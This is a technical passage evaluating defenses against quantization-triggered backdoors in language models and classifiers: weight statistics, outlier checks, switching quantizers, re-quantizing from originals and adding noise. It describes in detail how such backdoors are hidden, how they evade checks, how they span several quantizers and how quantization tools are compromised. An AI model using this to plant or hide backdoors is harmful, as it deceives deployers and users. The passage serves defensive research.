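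Liu and Yan offer a structural explanation. The attack determines which cell each weight occupies but not its position within the cell, so the training that restores good behavior doesn't drive weights toward the edges. The change that carries the backdoor is also small, about 3% of the weights' overall size, and spread over hundreds of millions of weights. If that change is unrelated to the original weights, it raises their total squared size by 0.03², or 0.09%. Ordinary rounding changes the weights about three times as much as the backdoor does.

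The claim about edges is too strong as a general rule, because a weight can stay in its cell and still end up at the edge, and longer or more forceful training would push more weights there. This attack retrains only some of the layers and keeps each weight in the overlap of its cells under three quantizers, NF4, FP4 and LLM.int8(). Since 8-bit cells are usually much narrower than 4-bit ones, the boundaries that weights reach will mostly be 8-bit ones, and a count based on NF4 cells could miss weights that collect there. The matching statistics are good evidence that this attack can evade these checks, but they come from one attack on two fairly small models.

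### Large rounding errors in image classifiers

An older result on image classifiers seems to suggest the opposite. *Nearest is Not Dearest* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024) linked the activation of quantization-triggered backdoors to the size of neuron-level rounding errors. Under round-to-nearest, the weights closest to a rounding boundary have the largest errors.

They tested this on three ResNet-18 classifiers that carried the backdoor of Ma and colleagues. Reversing the rounding direction for the 10% of "neurons" with the largest errors cut the attack success rate to nearly 0%. They use "neuron" loosely, since their formula sets the direction for each weight. Reversing it where errors were smallest helped less. In the 4-bit tests, the results fluctuated much more, and clean accuracy could fall sharply.

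The two findings are compatible, because Li and colleagues tested which weights the backdoor depends on, whereas Liu and Yan counted how many weights lie near the edges. Every model has a top 10% of weights by rounding error. On an even grid with uniform positions, these are the weights within 5% of a cell's width from either edge. They can matter more to a backdoor than other weights do, even if the model has no more of them than a clean model.

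The type of attack and the size of the model may also matter. Li and colleagues describe the classifier attacks as training the full-precision and quantized behavior together, which may place weights differently than training inside fixed cells does. A ResNet-18 has only about 11 million weights, so an attacker can spread the change across far fewer weights than in a language model.

Whole-model statistics can also hide a local change. Moving 100,000 weights to the boundaries raises the near-boundary fraction of a 4-billion-weight model by only about 0.0025 percentage points, but if all of them are in one layer of a million weights, that layer's fraction rises by about 10 percentage points. Counting layer by layer takes almost no extra compute, though testing hundreds of layers makes a false alarm more likely. Counting near-boundary weights in the tampered classifiers and reversing large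 rounding errors in a tampered agent would help show which of these explanations is right.

### Checking for outlier weights

The outlier route should leave much clearer traces in the weights. In the attack from *Widening the Gap*, the attacker trains one part of the network to suppress misbehavior that the rest has learned, then plants outliers in that part so that quantization disables it. Seo and colleagues reproduced this attack. In the eight set-ups where it worked, the average attack success rate rose from 0% at 16-bit precision to 68.17% after quantization.

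The arithmetic of rounding limits how well an attacker can hide such outliers. Let M be the largest absolute weight in a block. On an even grid of fifteen values the step size is M/7, and a weight rounds to zero only if it is smaller than half a step:

$$|w| < \frac{M}{14}.$$

An 8-bit grid with 127 steps on each side of zero rounds weights smaller than M/254 to zero, where M is the largest absolute weight in the block. In a clean block of 64 normally distributed weights, the largest is typically about 2.5 standard deviations. To erase a weight of one standard deviation, the attacker needs an outlier of at least 14 standard deviations on the 4-bit grid and 254 on the 8-bit grid.

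A defender can compare the largest weight in each block with the median size, and count how many weights quantize to zero. In the clean 4-bit block above, about 14% would, compared with about 93% if the largest weight were ten times bigger. Counting zeros also works for quantizers that choose their scale in other ways, provided the defender has a clean model in the same format for comparison. Counting the weights near rounding boundaries can't replace these checks, because most of the weights that become zero lie well inside the wide range that rounds to zero, and the fraction near a boundary may even fall.

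Clean models also have some large weights. Those in the table above have a kurtosis of 3.50, so their weight distributions have heavier tails than a bell curve. Comparing each matrix with the same matrix in the public base model would probably reduce false alarms. The matching kurtosis in Liu and Yan's test doesn't show how well an outlier check works, because their attack doesn't plant outliers.

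Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, used outliers to build an adaptive attacker against their own defense. In the image classifiers, the attacker trained every layer to contain a weight near 10 and encouraged activations near 50 when the trigger was present. Listing each layer's largest weights would expose the large weights, but the large activations appear only if the tester has the trigger. They give the resulting step size for 8-bit quantization as 10/7, or about 1.43, but that is the step size for a 4-bit grid. An 8-bit grid would have a step size of 10/127, or about 0.08, so an outlier of 10 would distort it much less.

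Inspecting the original model's weights also can't reveal tampering in the quantization software. Yang and colleagues exclude such attacks from the scope of their defense. If the quantizer is deterministic, a user can repeat the compression with a trusted copy of the software and check whether the stored values match.

### Measuring rounding errors on real inputs

The effect of rounding depends on where each weight sits in its matrix, but every statistic in the table except the singular-value share does not depend on position. Suppose a unit has weights of 0.34 and 0.26 and receives inputs of 1 and −1. Its output is 0.08 at full precision and 0 after both weights round to 0.3, so rounding lowers it by 0.08. If the weights trade places, rounding raises the output by 0.08, from −0.08 to 0, even though the set of rounding errors is the same.

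Yang and colleagues tested how much this arrangement matters in an attacked model. Their defense subtracts a multiple α of the quantization shift, Q(W) − W, from the original weights W before quantizing them. It suppressed the backdoor best with α between 0.2 and 0.4. When they shuffled the shift's values within each layer, the best α was about 0.8, two to four times as large. Shuffling preserves the shift's mean, variance and overall size, so those statistics cannot be used to distinguish the two versions.

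Seo and colleagues used a measurement that keeps the arrangement. They ran the quantized model on ordinary prompts, fed each layer's input to both the full-precision and quantized versions of that layer, and subtracted the outputs:

$$c(x) = f_{\text{full}}(x) - f_{\text{quantized}}(x).$$

Giving both versions the same input separates the layer's own rounding errors from drift in earlier layers. They then measured the typical size of these differences and how much of their energy (the sum of their squares) lay along the strongest direction.

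| Attacked model and behavior | Size relative to clean copy | Energy in strongest direction, clean | Energy in strongest direction, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, content injection | 1.21 times | 25.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, jailbreak | 1.17 times | 22.4% | 32.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, over-refusal | 1.15 times | 16.2% | 32.0% |

The differences were larger and more concentrated in all three attacked models. Their strongest directions had also changed, with an overlap of only 0.13 to 0.33 between clean and attacked copies, where 1 means the same direction.

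A defender can't use this directly as a detector, because the size ratios and overlaps require a clean copy. Seo and colleagues used clean copies only for diagnosis, and their repair, ReQOR, relies on the output differences alone. A defender can measure the energy share without a clean copy, but a result of 32% means little without the untampered model's value to compare it with.

A 29% cutoff would classify all six models correctly, but it is based on those same models, and the clean values already range from 16.2% to 25.2%. The comparison also doesn't show how much a benign fine-tune would concentrate the differences. A group of trusted fine-tunes could provide a better baseline, as it can for behavioral tests, but a defender would have to validate the cutoff on models that weren't used to choose it.

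An attacker might also learn to evade the measurement. Seo and colleagues did not test attacks designed to keep these differences small on ordinary inputs. The backdoors they tested needed no trigger, so the result may not carry over to a backdoor that stays inactive on ordinary prompts.

Yang and colleagues also found that quantization affects the backdoor loss differently in clean and attacked models. This loss is lower when a model is closer to producing the attacker's intended output. Quantization consistently lowered it in attacked models, but in clean models it changed little and usually rose slightly. Computing the loss requires knowing the attacker's goal. A defender could guess a goal, such as refusing harmless requests, but that would be a more sensitive behavioral test, not a general check for tampering.

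### The cost of false alarms

Even a fairly accurate check produces mostly false alarms if tampering is rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 carries a compression-triggered backdoor, and a check detects 90% of tampered models but flags 5% of clean ones. Among 1,000 models, it would flag about 51, and about 50 of those would be clean. A deployer who rejected every flagged model would discard many clean ones and might accuse honest publishers of tampering.

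If an alarm only prompts more behavioral testing, a false alarm wastes some compute and evaluator time. If it prompts treatment, the downside depends on the method. Seo and colleagues applied five defenses to clean quantized versions of four small language models. Averaged over the models, the change in MMLU score ranged from a loss of 1.6 percentage points to a gain of 1.5, although the defense with the largest gain also needs extra memory. When treatment has so little downside, treating every model from an untrusted source makes more sense than waiting for a weight check to flag one.

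## Switching to a different quantization method

One defense is to keep the original model's weights unchanged but quantize them with a different method. In the rounding-cell attack, the attacker chooses the published weights so that particular quantizers round them to values that produce the misbehavior. Another quantizer has different rounding cells, so it may round the same weights to values that don't produce it.

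Consider again a block whose largest weight is 0.7. One of its weights is 0.26 in the misbehaving model, and the attacker publishes it as 0.34. Three grids store the two values as follows:

| Full-precision value | Even 4-bit grid | NF4 | Even 8-bit grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 (misbehaving model) | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 0.34 (published model) | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

The attack targets the evenly spaced 4-bit grid, which stores both values as 0.30. The 8-bit grid stores them as different values. Its steps are only 0.0055 wide, so every weight stays very close to its published value, and the quantized model should mostly behave like the benign original. NF4 also stores the two values differently, but it moves the published weight to 0.31, close to the attacker's 0.30. Other weights will land further from the attacker's values, so it is hard to predict whether the misbehavior will survive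 a move from one 4-bit format to another.

### Re-quantizing the original

1. Download the full-precision original from its publisher and record the exact version.
2. Install a quantization tool from its official source and fix the version.
3. Choose a quantizer that the attacker is less likely to have targeted. LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4 are obvious targets because popular libraries apply them with a single setting, and so are the common GGUF k-quants. GPTQ with private calibration data is harder to predict.
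4. Quantize the model locally and keep a record of the settings.
5. Compare the new version with the original, using the same behavioral tests as before.

If the old quantized version misbehaved and the new one passes, either ordinary compression damage or tampering could explain the difference. In the case of tampering, dropping the model is safer than deploying the version that passed. Dardini and colleagues suggest looking for such differences by testing a model under several quantizers and flagging it if its behavior is inconsistent.

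### When only a quantized file is available

Switching works only if the new method is applied to the original model. A 4-bit file made with the even grid stores the published value of 0.34 as 0.30 and doesn't contain the original value. Converting that file to the 8-bit grid gives 0.30, and converting it to NF4 gives 0.31, so either conversion reproduces the misbehaving model fairly closely. Applying the 8-bit grid to the original would have stored 0.34.

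Fine-tuning the unpacked weights and then quantizing them again is not a reliable defense either. Liu and Yan warn that the second rounding can reactivate misbehavior that the fine-tuning had suppressed, though they say this effect has hardly been studied.

The person who made the file may be honest and still spread the backdoor in its active form. Egashira and colleagues describe this scenario in *Mind the Gap*. A trustworthy uploader is therefore good evidence that the conversion was done honestly, but not that the model is safe. The user should trace the file back to the original model and quantize that. If the original is unavailable, the user can only test the file as it is or use another model.

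### How 8-bit attacks fared under 4-bit quantizers

Dardini and colleagues fitted attacks to LLM.int8() and then quantized the published models with NF4, FP4 and a format they call INT4. They measured how much of each attack survived with a transfer ratio:

$$T(q_a \to q_d) = \frac{A(q_d)}{A(q_a)}.$$

Here q_a is the quantizer the attacker planned for, q_d is the one the user deploys, and A is the strength of the attack. A ratio of 1 means the attack kept its full strength, and 0 means it disappeared. For the two translation models, A is the share of friend-or-foe terms that the model inverts.

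| Model | Inverted under INT8 | Inverted under NF4 | Ratio for NF4 | Ratio for FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200-1.3B | 83.99% | 46.33% | 0.552 | 0.061 |
| M2M100-1.2B | 86.44% | 5.46% | 0.063 | 0.072 |

With NLLB, more than half of the attack survived the switch to NF4, but only 6% survived the switch to FP4, which uses the same number of bits. With M2M100, both switches removed nearly all of the attack.

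The M2M100 result is weak evidence that switching methods removes the backdoor, because the model translated poorly under NF4. Its BLEU score on a neutral benchmark was only 8.64, compared with 35.36 for NLLB. A model that translates this badly may fail to invert terms because it fails to translate them at all, so the switch may have done more to damage translation than to remove the backdoor.

The ratios for INT4 and FP4 are also identical to three decimals in all four models that Dardini and colleagues tested. The two labels probably refer to the same quantizer, since bitsandbytes, the library that provides these formats, uses FP4 by default in its 4-bit mode. If so, the study covers two alternatives to INT8, not three.

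An attack fitted to narrow 8-bit cells can survive NF4, probably because narrow cells force the attacker to hide the misbehavior with very small weight changes. NF4's coarse rounding can erase these changes while leaving the misbehavior intact. In NLLB, the rounding moved the weights about 36 times as far as the hiding changes had. Dardini and colleagues consider their results consistent with this explanation, but rounding distance can't be the whole explanation, because FP4 also rounds coarsely and it suppressed the attack.

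Attackers can also make an attack more persistent. A variant raised NLLB's inversion rate under NF4 from 46.33% to 71.75% with no measured loss of BLEU. The same change raised M2M100's rate only from 5.46% to 7.34%.

The other two models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, are causal language models, which write text one token at a time from left to right. For these, A is a likelihood ratio m that measures political slant. A value of 1 is neutral, and values above 1 lean toward the attacker's side. The plain transfer ratio is misleading here, because a perfectly neutral model doesn't score 0. Llama scored 1.288 under INT8, so a neutral Llama would get a transfer ratio of 1/1.288, or 0.78. Dardini and colleagues therefore count only the slant above neutral. Call this excess e(q). It equals m(q) − 1 when the model leans toward the attacker's side and 0 otherwise. The corrected score is the ratio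 of the two excesses:

$$T_+ = \frac{e(q_d)}{e(q_a)}.$$

The formula also includes a tiny constant in the denominator so it is never zero. Under NF4, Llama scored 0.877, which gives a plain ratio of 0.681 but a corrected score of 0. Gemma's plain ratio was 0.769, and its corrected score was also 0. Under FP4, the corrected score was 0 for Llama and 0.079 for Gemma, so switching removed nearly all of the slant in both models.

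These single runs all go from 8 bits to 4, so they don't show how well an attack fitted to NF4 would work under an 8-bit quantizer, the switch favored in the example at the start of this section.

### Why GPTQ broke an attack that AWQ preserved

In a small experiment, Liu and Yan extended their attack on agents to AWQ and GPTQ. The attack never activated at full precision. They report utility as a share of the untampered base model's score.

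| Quantizer | Attack success rate | Utility at full precision | Utility after quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ | 87% | 95% | 78% |
| GPTQ | 0% | 95% | 80% |

Because AWQ rounds each weight independently, a published weight that stays in its cell keeps its stored value, whatever happens to the other weights.

GPTQ passes each rounding error on to the weights it has yet to round, so the stored model can change even when every published weight stays in its cell. Suppose a unit has two weights that always receive equal inputs, and the step size is 0.1. In the misbehaving model the weights are 0.30 and 0.33. GPTQ stores the first as 0.3 with no error, so it also stores the second as 0.3. If the attacker publishes 0.34 in place of the 0.30, GPTQ still stores it as 0.3, but adds the error of 0.04 to the second weight. That weight becomes 0.37, which rounds to 0.4.

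Error feedback breaks the match between the published model and the misbehaving one, but it doesn't remove misbehavior. Liu and Yan applied GPTQ to the attacker's model before the hiding step, and the model still misbehaved.

An earlier experiment by Egashira and colleagues shows that GPTQ can fail as a defense. They aimed their estimated-range attack at 4-bit GPTQ on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the share of code completions without security flaws fell from 96.0% at full precision to 42.6% after quantization. For HQQ, which optimizes its grid without calibration data, the share fell from 88.4% to 13.0%. Their content-injection attack hardly worked on either method. The planted brand name appeared in 1.1% of answers under GPTQ and 1.3% under HQQ, compared with 40.2% under GGUF. Insecure code may have survived the imprecise match better because a security flaw can enter code in many ways, while a brand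 name or a tool call has to come out exactly right.

The outlier attack in *Widening the Gap* doesn't depend on keeping weights in their rounding cells, and it also works against GPTQ. Switching to GPTQ is therefore a sensible defense against rounding-cell attacks, but it doesn't guarantee safety.

### Attacks that cover several quantizers

An attacker who expects users to switch can fit one model to several quantizers by keeping each weight in a range where they all give the intended result. In the block above, all values from about 0.27 to 0.35 round to one entry on the even 4-bit grid and to one entry under NF4. Including the 8-bit grid narrows that range to a width of at most 0.0055. Covering more quantizers leaves less room to hide the misbehavior, but experiments show that enough can remain.

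Liu and Yan built agents to misbehave when a single published file was quantized to NF4, FP4 or INT8. Across 18 combinations of model and attack, the success rate in the most vulnerable format ranged from 76% to 100%. That format was NF4 in seven cases, FP4 in six and INT8 in five, so a user could not have known which one to avoid. The main results give only the highest rate for each combination, so switching formats may have helped in some cases. When Liu and Yan tailored the attack to one format, it took effect only under that format.

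In 2025, Egashira and colleagues targeted nine GGUF k-quants with a single attack. Their tampered Llama-3.1-8B mentioned the planted brand in 0.9% of answers at full precision and in 23.9% to 85.9% after quantization, depending on the format. Targeting all nine formats made the attack weaker under the 6-bit format Q6_K, where the brand appeared in 55.9% of answers, compared with 80.5% when the attack targeted Q6_K alone. Even so, switching from one k-quant to another gives a user little protection from this attack.

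*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, from November 2026, describes an adapter attack that doesn't require the attacker to know the user's quantizer. The attacker trains the adapter to respond to the rounding errors that quantization introduces into the clean base model. Training covers five 4-bit methods and artificial variations of their errors. The paper's three adapters moderate content, label the sentiment of financial text, and choose which function to call.

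| Quantizer used at deployment | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| The five configurations used in training | 47.67% to 100% |
| Round-to-nearest, AWQ and GPTQ with other settings | 24.67% to 99.67% |
| 4-bit GGUF, HQQ and AutoRound | 40.33% to 77.80% |
| LLM.int8() | 12.05% to 15.67% |

Under the five training configurations, untampered adapters produced the attacker's answer in at most 10% of cases.

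Changing the calibration data helped with GPTQ. On the financial task, the attack's success rate fell from 100% with the attacker's calibration sample to between 46% and 80% with three others. With AWQ, it stayed at about 99% regardless of the sample.

Moving to 8 bits helped most, probably because the adapter responds to rounding errors and 8-bit errors are much smaller. Even at 8 bits, the function-calling adapter chose the attacker's function in 12.05% of the targeted cases, whereas the untampered one never did.

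Switching works well against a narrower version of the attack, trained only on NF4. This version succeeded in 92% to 100% of cases under NF4, but its success rate under the other four methods never exceeded 42.67% and was close to zero on the function-calling task. Switching can therefore defeat an attack trained on one method but leave a broader one largely intact. The user doesn't know which kind they face, so retesting after the switch matters more than the switch itself. In the same study, comparing each adapter's decisions before and after quantization caught the attack in at least 99% of trials under every training configuration.

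### Compromised quantization tools

An attacker can plant the backdoor through the quantization tool. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* describes QuRA, an attack that needs no tampering with the original model. The attacker alters the tool's rounding code so that it rounds selected weights up or down to create a backdoor activated by a trigger in the input. On the image classifier VGG-16, QuRA reached a 100% attack success rate and reduced accuracy by only 0.8%. In a preliminary test, 4-bit quantization gave the attacker more freedom than 8-bit quantization because its steps are wider, so rounding a weight in the other direction changes it more.

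If the quantization tool's code has been altered, switching formats within that tool may not help, since the altered code could affect every format. The remedy is to quantize the original model again with a trusted tool, even if the format stays the same.

The paper considers several ways a tool could be compromised. An attacker might publish a malicious package under a name that resembles a legitimate one, or insert malicious code into a library the tool depends on. A dishonest employee or service provider could alter a hosted service. Installing from the official source and checking the package's cryptographic hash guard against look-alike packages, but not against malicious code in an official release. Quantizing locally is safer than using a hosted service, because users of a hosted service usually can't inspect the code it runs and have to hand over their calibration data.

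A user can check the output of plain round-to-nearest by confirming that no weight has moved by more than half a step, apart from tiny arithmetic differences. If the step size is 0.1 and the file stores 0.34 as 0.4, the error is 0.06, so the tool didn't round to nearest. This check doesn't work for GPTQ, which legitimately moves some weights further. To check GPTQ's output, the user has to repeat the compression with a trusted copy of the tool, using the same calibration data and settings.

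### What switching costs

NF4 and the k-quants need no calibration data. AWQ and GPTQ do, so the user must assemble a suitable sample and have hardware that can run the original model on it.

The new format also has to run on the intended device. llama.cpp requires GGUF files, while AWQ and GPTQ models need other inference software that supports both the format and the processor. Liu and Yan describe AWQ and GPTQ as common in high-throughput serving, and the load-time formats as the standard choice for local use on a single graphics card. Speed depends on the model, the software and the processor, so a deployer should measure it on the intended device.

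Memory may rule out the 8-bit option. Storing a model with 9 billion weights takes about 9 gigabytes at 8 bits and 4.5 at 4 bits, not counting the quantization scales. Dardini and colleagues give 6 to 8 gigabytes as the typical memory of a tactical handheld device, which would fit only the 4-bit version.

Utility can change sharply from one quantizer to another, even at the same number of bits. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* reports F1 scores (precision and recall combined into one number out of 100) for the untampered adapters, each on a different base model.

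| Task | Full precision | NF4 | FP4 | Round-to-nearest | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | 88.19 | 90.23 | 91.19 | 92.24 | 91.30 | 90.95 |
| Financial sentiment | 95.58 | 94.76 | 93.94 | 79.21 | 78.74 | 95.78 |
| Function choice | 98.92 | 99.39 | 98.90 | 98.81 | 98.55 | 98.81 |

The choice of quantization method hardly mattered on two of the tasks. On financial sentiment, switching from NF4 to GPTQ would have gained one point, but switching to AWQ would have lost 16. AWQ isn't generally that much worse, so the loss probably reflects this combination of model, task and settings. Deployers should therefore measure utility on their own task after switching.

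Utility falls more predictably when the new format uses fewer bits. In one set of tampered Llama-3.1-8B models from Egashira and colleagues, MMLU was about 65.7% at full precision, 65.5% with the 6-bit k-quant, 64.6% with a 4-bit one and 53.0% with the 2-bit one. Switching to a 2-bit format would therefore reduce utility far more than switching among formats of 4 bits or more, and the backdoor still worked at 2 bits.

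## Adding random noise before quantization

Switching quantizers moves the rounding boundaries but leaves the original weights unchanged. A user who needs a particular format can instead keep the quantizer and shift each weight slightly at random before rounding. Ma and colleagues proposed this in 2021 as a low-effort precaution for people who can't retrain a model. It needs no calibration data and takes one pass through the model file.

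1. Load the original model at 32-bit precision.
2. Choose a noise level σ (sigma), the standard deviation of a bell curve centered on zero. For each weight that the quantizer will round, draw an independent random number from that curve and add it to the weight.
3. Quantize the noisy copy with the quantizer and settings planned for production.
4. Run the behavioral tests on the quantized model and measure its utility.
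5. Deploy the exact file that passed. A second draw of noise gives a different model, which needs its own test.

The first step needs 32-bit precision. In bfloat16, if noise with a σ of 0.0001 were added to a weight near 0.34, the sum would round back to the original weight.

The method also needs the original, unquantized model. In an already quantized file, every weight is well inside the range that rounds to its current value, so small noise will almost never change the rounded result, and large noise will scatter it around the attacker's value.

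### How many weights change their stored value

Noise changes a stored value when it carries the weight across a rounding boundary. For a boundary at distance d, the chance is

$$P(Z > d/\sigma),$$

where Z is a standard normal variable. The weight of 0.34 lies in the cell from 0.25 to 0.35, so its nearest boundary is 0.01 away. With a σ of 0.01 the chance is P(Z > 1), or about 16%. Roughly one time in six, the quantizer will store 0.4 instead of 0.3. The other boundary is nine standard deviations away and plays no part.

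To get the share for a whole model, average this chance over all positions in the cell. If positions are uniform in cells of width s, the distance to the nearest boundary is uniform between 0 and s/2. When σ is small beside s,

$$\frac{2}{s}\int_0^{s/2} P(Z > d/\sigma)\,\mathrm{d}d \;\approx\; \frac{2\sigma}{s}\int_0^{\infty} P(Z>u)\,\mathrm{d}u \;=\; \frac{2}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{s} \;\approx\; 0.80\,\frac{\sigma}{s}.$$

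With a step size of 0.1 and a σ of 0.01, about 8% of the weights change their stored value.

The share of stored values that the noise changes depends on σ/s, and the step size s varies widely within one model. In a block whose largest weight is 0.7, a σ of 0.001 changes 0.8% of the stored values on the even 4-bit grid and 14% on the 8-bit grid. If the next block's largest weight is 0.07, its steps are ten times smaller, and the same noise changes 8% of its 4-bit values. A single σ therefore can't disturb every layer, block and bit width equally.

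Measured cell widths give an idea of the real sizes. For Qwen2.5-3B, Egashira and colleagues report in *Mind the Gap* that the cells are 0.00068 wide on average under LLM.int8() and 0.0070 under NF4. If every cell had the average width, noise would change these shares of the stored values (the larger ones come from the exact calculation, because the approximation fails once σ is close to s):

| σ | LLM.int8() | NF4 |
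|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 12% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 74% | 11% |
| 0.01 | 97% | 73% |

Noise also moves the grid. If it raises the largest weight in the block from 0.7 to 0.71, the 4-bit step grows to 0.1014 and the boundary at 0.35 moves to 0.355. The 2024 attack by Egashira and colleagues keeps each block's largest weight fixed to prevent such shifts, but noise reintroduces them.

### Why the benign behavior comes back

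Ma and colleagues found that small noise changed the stored integers by at most one, for example from 54 to 53 or 55. By their explanation, these changes were enough to disrupt the backdoor without hurting accuracy.

Noise may also restore some of what rounding removed. The unit from the introduction adds up a thousand weights, each published as 0.34, so its sum is 340 at full precision and 300 after rounding. If noise with a σ of 0.01 is added before rounding, about 159 of the weights round up to 0.4, and the sum rises to about 316. With a σ of 0.05, the sum averages 340, with a random scatter of about 2, because the errors in the individual weights cancel.

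The noise can be much smaller than the cell width if the attacker hid the misbehavior with small changes. Suppose the misbehaving model's weights are spread evenly across cells of width 0.1, and the hiding step raises each weight by 0.005, or to the edge of its cell if that is closer. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 then moves about 10.5% of the weights up a cell and 5.7% down a cell. Because more weights move up than down, the average stored value rises by 0.0047, nearly as much as the hiding step raised the weights.

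Noise has a price, because it adds to the rounding error. For uniform positions, the average squared error becomes

$$\frac{s^2}{12} + \sigma^2.$$

With the average widths for Qwen2.5-3B, a σ of 0.001 raises the typical error from 0.0020 to 0.0023 under NF4 and from 0.0002 to 0.0010 under LLM.int8(). The LLM.int8() error grows fivefold but is still half the NF4 error without noise. A σ of 0.01 raises the error to about 0.010 in both formats, five times the NF4 error without noise, and a model is unlikely to remain usable with an error that large.

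### Tests on language models

Egashira and colleagues ran the first such test on a language model in 2024. They used one small model, Phi-2, which they had tampered with so that it would write insecure code after 8-bit quantization with LLM.int8(). All figures are percentages.

| σ | Code without flaws, full precision | Code without flaws, 8-bit | HumanEval, 8-bit | TruthfulQA, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
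| 0 | 98.0 | 18.5 | 43.6 | 36.9 |
| 0.0001 | 97.9 | 32.6 | 47.0 | 37.3 |
| 0.001 | 98.4 | 97.5 | 47.8 | 39.7 |
| 0.01 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 13.8 | 17.7 |

Noise at 0.001 removed almost the whole gap between the full-precision and quantized models. Both benchmark scores also rose, including the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. At 0.01 the code looked even safer, but the model could barely program.

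The result at a noise level of 0.001 supports the idea of restoration. The tampered model wrote flawless code 97.5% of the time after quantization, compared with 74.2% for an untampered Phi-2 under the same quantizer. If the noise had only broken the misbehavior, the two scores should have been close, so the attacker's training for safe-looking code had survived quantization.

This test covered only one model, one behavior and one quantizer, and Egashira and colleagues warned that noise might have effects that benchmarks miss. In 2025 they found that noise worked about as well on GGUF k-quants. Qwen2.5-3B did best with a σ of 0.001, while 0.0001 was enough for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.001 noticeably reduced its utility. The best noise level depended more on the model than on the quantizer.

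That is a little surprising, given how strongly the share of changed weights depends on cell width. The explanation may be that the noise mainly has to exceed the changes the attacker made to hide the backdoor, which can be tiny in any format when a model has billions of weights. Nobody has tested this directly, but some figures from Seo and colleagues (2026) fit it. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a σ of 0.0001 cut content injection from 36% to 4% under 8-bit quantization and from 30% to 9% under NF4, although NF4 cells are far wider.

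### The noise sweep on image classifiers

In June 2026, Yang and colleagues tried the same three noise levels on image classifiers that had a rounding-cell backdoor with an input trigger. Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, is much harder than CIFAR-10, which has ten. Each table entry gives the attack success rate after 8-bit quantization, with clean accuracy in parentheses, both in percent.

| Classifier and dataset | No noise | σ = 0.0001 | σ = 0.001 | σ = 0.01 |
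|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | 97.0 (92.9) | 13.4 (92.4) | 8.6 (92.3) | 2.5 (88.9) |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 97.5 (94.3) | 7.9 (94.1) | 6.8 (94.0) | 43.1 (89.5) |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 97.3 (93.6) | 18.7 (93.1) | 5.8 (92.8) | 1.2 (84.3) |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 97.9 (62.7) | 51.5 (62.1) | 28.0 (61.9) | 34.6 (45.5) |
| MobileNetV2, Tiny-ImageNet | 98.0 (49.7) | 12.0 (48.0) | 6.5 (48.1) | 0.6 (1.3) |

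The middle noise level works fairly well on four of the five. On ResNet-18 with Tiny-ImageNet, the backdoor still fires more than a quarter of the time at the best setting. The lowest attack success rate in the table, 0.6%, comes from a MobileNetV2 whose accuracy has fallen close to the 0.5% expected from random guessing.

More noise isn't always safer. Both ResNet-18 classifiers were worse at a noise level of 0.01 than at 0.001. Ma and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2021 when they added noise to two CIFAR-10 classifiers. As σ grew, attack success fell, rose and then fell again. They attributed the rise to the noise wiping out the fine-tuning that hid the backdoor, so that even the full-precision model began to respond to the trigger. Clean accuracy hardly changed during the rise, so a defender monitoring only accuracy would not have noticed it.

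At 4 bits, the lowest noise level gave little protection. With a σ of 0.0001, attack success was 84.6% on VGG13 and 97.0% on MobileNetV2 (both on CIFAR-10), compared with 13.4% and 18.7% at 8 bits. This fits the crossing formula, since the steps of a 4-bit grid are about 18 times as wide as those of an 8-bit grid. The changes that hide the backdoor may also take up more of each cell, because they are spread over far fewer weights than in a language model.

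### Choosing σ without seeing the attack

The experimenters chose all of these "best" levels knowing which σ stopped the attack, which a real deployer would not know. Yang and colleagues picked the noise level they reported for each classifier by weighing accuracy against attack success. Egashira and colleagues found theirs by trying several, and left a rule for setting σ in advance to future work.

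Choosing σ only for the highest benchmark score is a bad rule for a defender. Seo and colleagues tested each model against nine combinations of attack and behavior. The table gives their results as the highest attack success rate among the nine, averaged over three formats.

| Model | MMLU at 0.0001 | MMLU at 0.001 | Highest attack success at 0.0001 | Highest attack success at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
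| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 61.8% | 60.2% | 33.1% | 3.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 50.0% | 45.5% | 43.3% | 5.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.5% | 55.5% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 57.3% | 56.4% | 47.6% | 10.9% |

MMLU favors 0.0001 for every model, and for every model that is the less safe choice.

A more sensible rule is to choose the largest σ that lowers utility by no more than a fixed amount. With a limit of 3 MMLU points below the undefended quantized model, the rule would select 0.001 for all four models. With a limit of 2 points, Gemma would get 0.0001 instead. The rule does much worse on the classifiers. If it allowed a loss of up to 2 points of clean accuracy and chose among the three levels that Yang and colleagues tested, it would have left the following attack success rates, where the second attack is the one by Hong and colleagues.

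| Attack | 8-bit, five classifiers | 4-bit, five classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding-cell | 6% to 28% | 31% to 98% |
| Hong and colleagues | 5% to 98% | 77% to 99% |

The rule for choosing the noise level doesn't explain every failure. For the second attack on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 at 4-bit quantization, attack success stayed above 96% at all three noise levels, so even a defender with full information could not have chosen one that worked.

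Whether the defense appears to succeed also depends on the benchmark. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with 8-bit quantization, noise with a σ of 0.01 reduced content injection to zero and raised TruthfulQA from 46.4% to 50.2%, but it lowered MMLU to 24.6%, about what random guessing among four answers would score.

Another option is a fixed default noise level, which has had a nearly fair test on language models. Yang and colleagues took the σ of 0.001 that had worked on Phi-2 and applied it unchanged to two other models. On Gemma-2B, noise cut the share of answers containing a planted brand name from 80–93%, depending on the format, to less than 3%. Over-refusal fell from 26–61% to 4–7%. Under NF4, though, MMLU dropped by 8 points in the brand-name test and 5 points in the over-refusal test.

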